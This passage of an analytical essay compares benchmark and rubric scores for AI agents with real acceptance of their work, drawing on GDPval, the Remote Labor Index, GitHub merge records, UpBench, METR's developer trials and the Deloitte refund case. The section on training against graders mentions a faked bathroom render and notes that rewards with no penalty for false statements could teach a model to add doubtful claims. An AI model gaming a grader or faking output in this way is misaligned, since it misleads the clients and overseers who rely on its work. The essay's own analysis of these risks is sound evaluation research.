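Agreement is also a poor guide to whether the grader would get a model's overall score right. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, and the grader disagrees with 34 of those 100 verdicts, so that agreement is 66%. If the grader errs equally in both directions, it also gives the AI 40 wins, but if it always errs in the AI's favour, it gives the AI 74.

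The grader's errors may tend to favour models similar to itself. It agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that AI models often favour their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak models, where it is easy to achieve. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's version would seldom be wrong.

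The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python and has trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks for such reasons and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Rubric scores beside automation rates

Four models have published scores on both the Remote Labor Index and AA-Briefcase, which uses a rubric to check office work based on scattered files. Anthropic lists all of these scores in one table, along with scores on FrontierCode 2.0.

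| Model | AA-Briefcase rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 32.4% | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2's rubric score is only 4.6 points higher than Fable 5.1's, but its automation rate is 23.4 points higher. GPT-6 Astra scores 9.5 points lower than Fable 5.1 on the rubric but slightly higher on the Remote Labor Index.

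The data can't show whether the rubric misses what clients care about, because there are other possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may have improved more at some kinds of work than at others. AA-Briefcase consists of spreadsheets, presentations and memos, so the model's reported strength in 3D design and motion probably helps it less there than on the Remote Labor Index. The threshold effect could also turn a small rise in average quality into a large rise in acceptance. Only a comparison in which people judged acceptance on AA-Briefcase's own deliverables could separate these explanations.

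Four models are also too few to establish a pattern. The rank correlation between the rubric and the Remote Labor Index is 0.4, which could easily be due to chance. The four models rank in the same order on FrontierCode as on the Remote Labor Index, but the bottom three are within eight projects of one another on the index, so their order is uncertain.

The table rules out a simple conversion between rubric scores and automation rates. Models with rubric scores between 52% and 62% all have automation rates of about 20%, and one with 66% has twice that. Rankings don't carry over to other kinds of work either. Fable 5.2 is far ahead on the Remote Labor Index but came 37th out of 44 models in Vals AI's test of legal work, where it completed 5.0% of tasks.

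### Ranking, tracking and absolute levels

FrontierCode and the Legal Agent Benchmark can rank models on the kind of work they cover, as long as everyone uses the same version and the same judges. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge can distinguish models whose performance differs widely. GDPval's grader is a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with their rivals because it may be biased.

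Tracking progress is harder, because the grader's errors have to stay the same over time. The Center for AI Safety considers its judge useful for following relative progress, but although the judge got the direction right, it made the increase look almost four times as large. Between the earlier models and the average of the two newer ones, acceptance by people rose from 3.3% to 7.3%, while acceptance by the judge rose from about 3% to 18.3%. The problem with strict rubrics is that their makers keep changing them. FrontierCode has had three versions in about half a year, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from its two versions of the legal test aren't comparable.

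None of these substitutes has been shown to estimate the absolute level of acceptance. People could still save effort by using an automated judge to sort the work. For GPT-5.5, they could have reviewed the 43 projects that the judge accepted and a random 50 of the 197 it rejected, or 93 projects instead of 240. The sample of rejected projects would show whether the judge was rejecting much acceptable work. This method saves less effort as agents improve and the judge accepts more projects.

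### Training against the grader

Developers also use these graders to train models. Grupen and colleagues designed the Legal Agent Benchmark's criteria partly as reward signals, and Harvey has since trained Tenet, a model based on the open-weight Kimi K3, on about 1,750 similar tasks. An AI judge marked each attempt, and the reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect result. The benchmark gives no partial credit, but partial credit is useful in training because it separates better attempts from worse ones when nearly all of them would otherwise score zero.

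Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a difference of nine percentage points. The difference was two points on a related set of contract tasks. Tenet also did better on two outside benchmarks that weren't used in its training, which suggests that it learned more than how to score well with one judge.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Harvey measured Tenet's score on the main benchmark but took Kimi K3's from Vals AI, so differences in set-up could account for some of the nine points. On APEX-Agents, an outside benchmark, Harvey's scaffold alone raised the untrained Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%. On the hard questions in a separate test of professional reasoning, training made no significant difference (36.0% before and 36.8% after).

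All of these results come from a rubric or a fixed answer. Harvey reports no test in which lawyers decided whether they would accept Tenet's work. The reward Harvey describes also has no penalty for false statements, so a model could learn to add doubtful claims that might meet another criterion. Harvey hasn't published a hallucination rate for Tenet that would show whether this happened.

Training on whole-project verdicts from an automated judge could go wrong more quickly. If GPT-5.5 had been rewarded for each project that the Remote Labor Index's judge accepted, at least 28 of its 43 rewards would have been for work that people had rejected. Such training could encourage work like the faked bathroom render.

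## What happens to agents' work in actual use

In nearly all the decisions behind the earlier figures, the client was imagined. There are some records of real clients' decisions, though fewer. Software projects decide in public whether to merge agents' code, a few studies and disputes concern paid work, and trials and surveys have covered people who use AI output in their jobs. Much of the work in these records comes from a person using AI, and often nobody recorded how much of it the person did.

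### Merge rates on public GitHub

The largest record of actual acceptance is AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents wrote on GitHub. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), its commonly used subset holds 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, sent to 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. Stars are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

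*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports merge rates for a filtered set of 7,156 pull requests. The last column of the table comes from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Account that opens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | The developer's |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | The developer's |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | The developer's |
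| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | The agent's own |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | The agent's own |

Overall, projects merged 69.3% of the agents' contributions. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches from models of roughly the same period and would have merged about 40% of those that passed the tests.

Other studies of agents' pull requests report different acceptance rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averages each agent's acceptance rate over different kinds of change and gets 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code and 45% for Copilot. One possible reason for Copilot's much lower figure is how undecided pull requests are counted. If a project merges 45 of an agent's 100 pull requests, closes 21 and leaves 34 open, it has merged 45% of all the pull requests but 68% of the decided ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*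 (2026) counts only decided pull requests, in projects with at least 500 stars. Those projects merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61%.

The ranking of agents isn't stable either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first and estimates that the odds of a merge are about seven times as high for Claude's pull requests as for Devin's. If Devin's merge rate is 61.6%, that implies a rate of about 92% for Claude, compared with 71.9% in the table. Chance alone can't explain a 20-point difference, even though the table's figure for Claude Code comes from only 139 pull requests.

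Comparing agents also largely means comparing the projects that use them, because only 8.3% of the projects in AIDev received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. An agent that is popular with small projects with relaxed review standards will have a high merge rate whatever the quality of its code.

In all these comparisons, though, agents that work through a developer's account do at least as well as those with their own accounts. In the table, the combined merge rate is 77% for the first group and 65% for the second. A developer who opens a pull request under their own name has a reason to check the code first and drop it if it is bad. Reviewers may also be more lenient with a colleague than with a bot. Or Codex, Cursor and Claude Code may have written better code. We can't tell from merge records which of these explanations is right.

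### Comparisons with human pull requests

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two comparisons in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. The first covered popular projects. The second, by Watanabe and colleagues, is the better comparison because it matched Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. The projects merged 83.8% of 567 agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

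This gap between agents and people is much smaller than the one in METR's study. But Watanabe and colleagues also found that only 54.9% of the merged agent pull requests were merged without further changes. Projects therefore accepted about 46% of all the agent's pull requests as submitted and another 38% after revision. The 46% is close to the 40% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers would have merged. Some revisions were probably optional, so more than 46% might have been acceptable as submitted.

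Acceptance also varies with the type and size of the change. Codex's acceptance rate was 92% for documentation, against an average of 83%, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that projects merge large changes less often. An agent's overall rate therefore depends on what people ask it to do. Suppose projects merge 90% of an agent's documentation and 60% of its new features. If 80% of its pull requests are documentation and the rest are new features, its merge rate is 84%. If only 20% are documentation, the rate falls to 66%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

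### Why merge rates can mislead

An agent has to attempt every task in a benchmark, but developers on GitHub choose which jobs to give it, and they tend to learn which ones it does badly. The agent's pull requests therefore don't include the jobs that developers kept for themselves.

Developers can also discard or edit bad work before anyone else sees it. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 40 are good. The developer submits all the good ones and throws away 80% of the bad ones. The project then receives 52 patches, and if it merges exactly the good ones, the merge rate is 77%. An observer who saw only GitHub's records would mistake this for the agent's success rate, which is 40%.

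The person who accepts the work may not be an independent judge. In a small project, one developer might launch the agent, open the pull request and merge it. In AIDev, only 39.7% of the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. If the full collection has about the same merge rate as the filtered set, projects merged at least 30% of all the agents' pull requests with no recorded review or comment from another account. A maintainer can read a patch carefully and merge it without commenting. But some of the accounts that commented were bots, which review agents' pull requests more often than people's.

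*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* tries to exclude cases with no human involvement by dropping pull requests without a human comment, which removed only 1,249 of 11,048. Most of the rest presumably include comments from the developers who launched the agents, since so few pull requests in AIDev involved anyone else. If so, the remaining pull requests had a person involved, but not necessarily an independent reviewer.

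Rejections can also be a misleading measure of code quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which researchers sorted rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because they broke the build or the tests. Only the last is clearly a fault in the code. Another study looked only at rejected pull requests with review comments and found that functional failures were the most common reason. Reviewers are more likely to explain a bug than to say they have lost interest, so a sample of commented rejections will contain a larger share of bugs.

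These biases mostly raise agents' merge rates above their success rate on jobs picked in advance, though abandoned and duplicate pull requests lower them. The data are also old. The commonly used part of AIDev ends in July 2025 and predates every model that now completes a fifth or more of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

### Agents on paid Upwork jobs

The freelance site Upwork tested three agents on 322 jobs for which clients had paid a fixed price (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *UpBench*). It chose simple, well-defined jobs, including translation, data entry, financial planning and small programming tasks.

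Experienced freelancers turned each job post into 5 to 20 criteria and graded the agents' work against them. The clients took no part in the grading. A job counted as complete if the work met every "critical" and "important" criterion. If the first attempt failed, the agent usually got the freelancer's comments and one more try.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Failed jobs rescued by the retry |
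|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The last column covers only failed jobs that got a second attempt. If every failed job had got one and second attempts had succeeded at the same rate, Claude would have finished with about 54% and the other two with 34% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of work. Working alone, Claude completed 68% of the web, mobile and software jobs but only 21% of the administrative ones. After feedback, those rates rose to 84% and 27%. The agents could read text attachments and save files but had no web access, so agents with more tools would probably have done better.

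These figures reflect actual use better than one-attempt scores do, because real clients send work back. It is unclear how much the comments helped, because Yi and colleagues had no control group in which agents tried again without feedback. GPT-5 passed 19.6% of jobs on the first attempt and 19.0% of those it retried. If all jobs had been equally hard and its failures were due to chance, it would have done just as well on a second attempt without comments. But the retried jobs were probably harder than average, so the comments most likely did some good.

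Yi and colleagues also calculate when a better but more expensive method is worth using. If s is the chance of success, V the value of a finished job and c the cost of the method, its expected value is sV − c. Comparing a high-success method H with a low-success method L, the two are equal when

V = (c_H − c_L)/(s_H − s_L)

Feedback raised Claude's completion rate by about 11.5 percentage points. If feedback added an average of $10 to the cost of each job, it would be worth the expense only for jobs worth more than about $87 to the client, which would rule out Upwork's smallest jobs.

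Yi and colleagues list "Rubrics ≠ client acceptance" first among the study's limitations. They told the freelancers to write criteria that anyone could check in a minute or two and to leave out subjective terms such as "professional", so a dull translation with the right number of words could pass. Under the published procedure, the agent also receives the rubric, which a freelancer bidding for the job would never see. On the other hand, a job failed if the work missed one "important" criterion, and some clients would have accepted that work.

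GPT-5 completed about 20% of UpBench jobs but at most 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects, which are more complex and require work that matches a professional's version.

Upwork earns money when clients hire people through its site, so it has an interest in finding that agents need human help. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, the company cut its forecast of 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it assumed AI would automate more work. Yi and colleagues published their method and limitations in detail, which helps readers judge the finding, but no outside group has repeated the feedback experiment.

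Citing Upwork figures, Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that managers trusted people, with or without AI, more than AI working alone, and that the difference was growing. Trust affects who gets hired, but a manager who distrusts AI in general might still accept a particular spreadsheet it made.

### The OpenAI and Upwork report

OpenAI and Upwork's joint study of demand for freelance work, *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), finds that clients have begun to ask for AI in more kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers. Among jobs in the same category and month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts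 recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

These contracts still went to freelancers, so the report provides little evidence about whether clients accept work that an agent has done alone. The extra hours might come from more ambitious projects and might also include repairs to a client's failed attempt with AI, but it's impossible to tell these apart from the postings alone. The figures run to April 2026 and show only associations. The budgets are what clients offered, not what they finally paid.

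OpenAI, which sells the AI, and Upwork, which takes a share of freelance spending, both gain from the conclusion that AI creates larger freelance projects. *Work at the Frontier* concentrates on demand, budgets and hours. Upwork's records of how often clients ask for revisions, open disputes or get refunds would be more useful for measuring client acceptance. Upwork could compare these rates between contracts in which freelancers used agents heavily and those in which they didn't.

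### A partial refund in Australia

The cases that become public, where a client rejected AI-assisted work or got money back, tend to be the embarrassing ones. In the best-known case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, and published the report in July 2025.

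Christopher Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, read Deloitte's report and noticed references to works that don't exist. One was a book supposedly by a law professor whom Rudge knew, on a subject outside that professor's field. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version dropped the false material and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model, through Microsoft's Azure service, in writing the report. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

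Deloitte's consultants were responsible for the report, so its faults can't count as the failure of an agent working alone. But the case shows that a client can accept work without noticing its defects. The client published the report and learned of the defects only when an outsider checked the references. An evaluator who judged the report in 20 minutes might well have accepted it too.

The department also partly accepted the work, keeping the recommendations and paying most of the fee. Clients can therefore accept work in part and pay for it in part, at least when they can separate the sound parts from the rest.

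Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such cases, because only some failures become public. Reporters cover a government report that cites invented sources, but a small firm that gets $50 back for a bad logo leaves no public record, and neither do clients who never notice the defects.

### Developers who were slower with AI

People who use AI at work accept or reject its output many times a day, and researchers can measure this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

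Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to be 24% faster, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The trial's developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Even a rejected suggestion takes time to request, wait for and read, and an accepted one may still need work. METR's rough repair estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches had allowed for a time saving, but there was none on real projects with real deadlines. The developers knew their code unusually well, so they had more to lose from handing over a task than a newcomer would.

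If people can be wrong by 39 percentage points about how much AI helps them, the fact that they keep using it or paying for it is weak evidence that its work is good enough.

### METR's second trial

Developers have since moved to stronger models and to agents that do whole tasks. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The estimates are changes in time per task, so negative numbers mean AI saved time.

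| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

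Suppose AI reduces the time developers spend on the tasks they submit by 4%, but they hold back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving across all tasks is 13%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Time also became harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours on a task no longer reflected the attention it took. Others wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, and some never finished the tasks they had to do by hand.

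An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a pattern that fits METR's explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea in advance of where AI would help, and withholding such tasks would have lowered the measured average. The highest estimate for an individual developer was 25%, though part of that may be luck, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

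METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The first conclusion is based partly on the trial's own results and partly on what developers told METR. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a sound result about one group using early-2025 tools, but a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

Survey estimates are much larger. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI tools made people three times as fast and, depending on the question, made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value should rise less than speed if AI mostly speeds up work that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

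Respondents also estimated that their work in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. The original trial was running that month, and its developers were slower with AI but convinced they were faster. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so both results can be right. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

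### What review does to GDPval's savings

GDPval also estimates how much time and money people would save by using AI output. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these savings from their measured times and win rates, without observing anyone use the output. They applied the try-then-repair rule, under which an expert reviews the AI's deliverable and redoes the task if it isn't good enough.

Reviewing and redoing the work takes away most of the apparent saving. Counting only the model's running time and fees, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert and 474 times cheaper. The average task cost $361 in expert time, so the model cost under a dollar. But reviewing its work cost $86, and the expert had to redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's version didn't win. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that trying GPT-5 once would cut the cost by a factor of only 1.18, saving about $55 per task.

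If the expert kept asking for new versions until one was good enough, the cost of the work would fall by a factor of 1.63. With GPT-4o, both strategies would cost more than doing the job by hand.

The $86 is an estimate of what a client would spend, and two choices behind it make AI look worse. It is based on the time graders took to compare deliverables the first time they saw a task, although a client who knows the job might need less. The calculation also includes no review cost for the human version, although a supervisor would often check that work too.

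The result looks better because the calculation assumes that the expert always knows whether the AI's version is good enough and never passes a bad one. But clients can miss defects, as the department that published Deloitte's report did, and people can badly misjudge how a tool affects their speed, as the developers in METR's trial did.

### Workers who receive poor AI output

Office workers also receive AI work they never asked for. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab popularised the word "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated content that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that it made up about 15% of the work they received and that each instance took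 nearly two hours to deal with.

The researchers estimated that this costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. They counted all the time people remembered spending as lost. But people probably remember the worst cases best, and some would have spent an hour on the document even if it had been good.

The definition is a bigger problem, because respondents have to report work that is both bad and AI-generated, and they often can't tell whether a colleague used AI. Vague, padded reports existed before language models, and a reader may now blame AI for all of them. AI use is hardest to recognise in good work, so such work seldom counts in AI's favour. The survey also has no figure for how much useless work people received from colleagues who hadn't used AI. BetterUp sells coaching and training to employers, who are more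 likely to buy if they think their staff use AI badly.

Programmers report a similar problem with output they did ask for. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 66% picked AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration. Asking programmers directly avoids having to guess who wrote the code. But the 66% is the share of people who have ever been annoyed by such answers, and someone who uses AI fifty times a day can be annoyed often and still accept most of its output.

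### How actual and judged acceptance compare

The most comparable figures all come from models of 2024 and 2025.

| Work | Who decided | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test-passing patches in METR's blind review | Maintainers, hypothetically | 40% (human patches 68%) |
| Claude Code pull requests, as submitted | Projects, actually | 46% |
| The same pull requests, after any changes | Projects, actually | 84% (human ones 91%) |
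| Claude Sonnet 4 on UpBench, first attempt | Freelancers, with a rubric | 40% |
| The same agent after one round of feedback | Freelancers, with a rubric | 51% |
| AI suggestions in METR's first trial | Developers, actually | Under 44% |

Open-source projects accept clearly more of agents' work than reviewers in studies say they would, and most of the difference seems to come from revisions after the first version. Projects accepted a little under half of Claude Code's pull requests unchanged, about the same share as METR's maintainers would have. They accepted most of the rest after revisions, which a reviewer in a study can't have made. The two rates for unchanged work, 40% and 46%, are close partly by chance, because the developers using Claude Code had chosen the tasks and could discard bad patches, while METR's agents had to attempt every issue.

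Real recipients can also be more lenient for reasons unrelated to the work. A maintainer may merge a slightly clumsy fix because a release is due or the contributor is a friend. Outside software, a worker who gets a muddled memo may fix it without complaint, and the sender will think it was fine.

Actual acceptance can be a poor measure of the work's value in two ways. First, a client may accept a report whose defects surface months later, and a merge rate or payment record will still count it as a success unless somebody corrects the record. Second, a recipient may accept each piece of work and still be worse off overall, as METR's first group of developers was, and an evaluator who looks only at the finished files could not detect this.

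Clients' standards also change. After the Deloitte affair, an Australian official would presumably check a consultant's footnotes. A low price can lower standards, since a shop owner who paid $5 for a poster won't expect what $200 would have bought. But if agents can make a passable logo for almost nothing, clients who still pay a designer may demand a better one.

A direct comparison would need clients and evaluators to judge the same deliverables. Clients with live jobs would agree to receive work from either an agent or a freelancer, without knowing which. Researchers would record whether each client accepted the first version, what changes they asked for, how much they finally paid and whether defects turned up in the next few months. Separately, evaluators with only the brief and the files would guess whether a reasonable client would accept each first version.

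A freelance site such as Upwork could run this, because it already handles the briefs, files and payments. It would have to compensate clients for bad work and give them a freelancer's version in time for their deadlines. Buying a freelancer's version for each of 200 jobs would cost about $127,000 at the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 per job.

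## What acceptance rates imply for forecasts of automation

A forecaster who uses acceptance rates to predict automation has to know how large the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates is, whether it is closing, and how much paid work agents take over once clients would accept their deliverables.

The size of the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates depends on the benchmark and the standard for acceptance. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged agents' patches at an adjusted rate 24 percentage points below the test scores. In Epoch AI's, the best models met 65% of the criteria on office work, but none of their 11 tasks would have been accepted. Of these studies, only METR's tracked both measures on the same work across several models, and it found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores. The Remote Labor Index covers newer models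 and shows how fast acceptance is rising, but its projects have no benchmark scores for comparison.

### The same scores on two scales

The threshold model assumes that the quality of agents' work follows a bell curve and that clients accept any work above a fixed bar. Each automation rate then corresponds to a distance between average quality and that bar.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
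|---|---|---|---|
| Best automation rate | 2.5% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| Average quality, in standard deviations below the bar | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Monthly gain in the rate since the previous column | | 1.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Monthly gain in quality since the previous column | | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In July, a forecaster who extended a straight line through the first two automation rates would have predicted a November score of 22%. Doing the same with the two quality figures would have given 30%. Assuming that the automation rate would keep multiplying by the same factor would have given 40%, close to the actual 41.3%, but that assumption also puts the score above 100% four months later.

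The choice of scale matters most at high automation rates. This table shows how long the best agent would take, counting from November 2026, to reach two higher rates.

| Assumption | Months to 90% | Months to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rises at its pace since July | 8 | 9 |
| Quality rises at its pace since July | 8 | 12 |
| Rate rises at its average pace since launch | 15 | 18 |
| Quality rises at its average pace since launch | 10 | 16 |

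The best agent has gained 1.74 standard deviations on the quality scale since launch, but it still needs a larger gain, of 2.27 standard deviations, to reach 98%.

These are illustrations, and I would not put much weight on any single row.

Each row extends a trend through only two of three scores, and the launch score is based on only six accepted projects. The true rate at launch could plausibly have been between about 1% and 5%, which puts average quality between 2.3 and 1.6 standard deviations below the bar. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample, the acceleration is about four times its standard error when measured in percentage points but only about 1.6 times when measured in quality, so chance could explain the acceleration in quality.

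The set-up also changed, with agents in July having more time, better software and a critic. If the launch agents would have scored 5% with that set-up, quality rose by 0.64 standard deviations between October and July instead of 0.96, which makes the later pace look even faster by comparison. Part of the November gain may also come from the set-up.

The simple model also assumes that quality follows a bell curve across all the projects. Suppose instead that 30% of the projects need something agents can't do at all, such as playing a game to test it, and that quality on the rest follows a bell curve. Four more months at the pace since July would then bring the automation rate to 62%, compared with 71% under the simple model, and the rate could never pass 70%.

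*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability can show whether progress is speeding up, because that requires a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Standard deviations of quality don't provide such a scale either, because they measure how much an agent's work varies from job to job, which can change from one model to the next.

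### Time horizons

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form,

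P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

On the same curve, an agent with a four-hour horizon reaches 98% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes, so a client can't count on it for every four-hour job. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that some work needs at least 98% reliability to be worth automating. Nobody can measure horizons at 99% without far more tasks, according to the same note, so the five-minute figure is only an illustration.

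Time horizons are more reliable for showing the trend than the level of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

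### Longer freelance projects are not harder for agents

The Center for AI Safety tried to apply time horizons to the Remote Labor Index and gave up. It grouped projects by how long the professionals reported spending on them and found that the July models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

An agent's horizon, the project length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, has a useful meaning only if its success rate falls as projects get longer. If the agent succeeds on about 16% of projects at every length, it has no horizon. If its success rate rises slightly with length, the fitted curve may cross 50% at some enormous length, and the agent would be expected to fail on most projects shorter than that.

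The Center's explanation is that other things matter more than a task's length. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but impossible for an agent, while agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. METR's January note mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, where the price of a job didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

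The evidence rules out a steep fall in success as projects get longer better than it rules out a gentle one. Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, so four equal groups would have averaged fewer than ten successes each. The professionals also recalled their hours imprecisely, which tends to hide any relationship between length and success. Length might still matter within one kind of work, such as 3D modelling, even if it doesn't matter across all kinds together. On GDPval, agents did get worse as tasks got longer.

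### METR on messier work

METR doesn't treat its horizons as a measure of how much work AI can automate. Its methods page gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do every job. The horizon corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, and someone who knows the project could do more. The tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

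According to the January note, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. This gap is relevant to the Remote Labor Index because many of its projects need graphical software.

METR's task set had also become too easy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, so its estimated horizon depended on a few long ones. A METR employee agreed in reply that the model's horizon was too long for the tasks to measure accurately.

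*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models have horizons of about a working week, and that these horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027, instead of in 2030 as METR's original trend projected.

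The update also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This is close to an acceptance test, because the researchers could have used the work.

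### Should the gap make forecasts later?

One view is that benchmarks overstate how useful agents are, so forecasts based on them predict automation too early. METR takes a mild version of this view in the merge study and advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not as decisive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to a common inference from the horizon trend, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Scale AI went further when the Remote Labor Index came out, writing that the fear of imminent, widespread automation was "not supported by the data" because agents failed 97.5% of the projects.

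A year later the failure rate was 58.7%, which greatly weakens Scale AI's argument. A score near zero shows that an agent can't yet do the work, but it gives little information about how soon it will, because large improvements hardly change the score if the work still falls short of what clients would accept. METR's advice holds up better because it concerns how to read a benchmark and doesn't predict the pace of progress.

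A second position treats the gap as a delay. If horizons in messy work are shorter than benchmark horizons but double equally fast, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(benchmark horizon / horizon in messy work)

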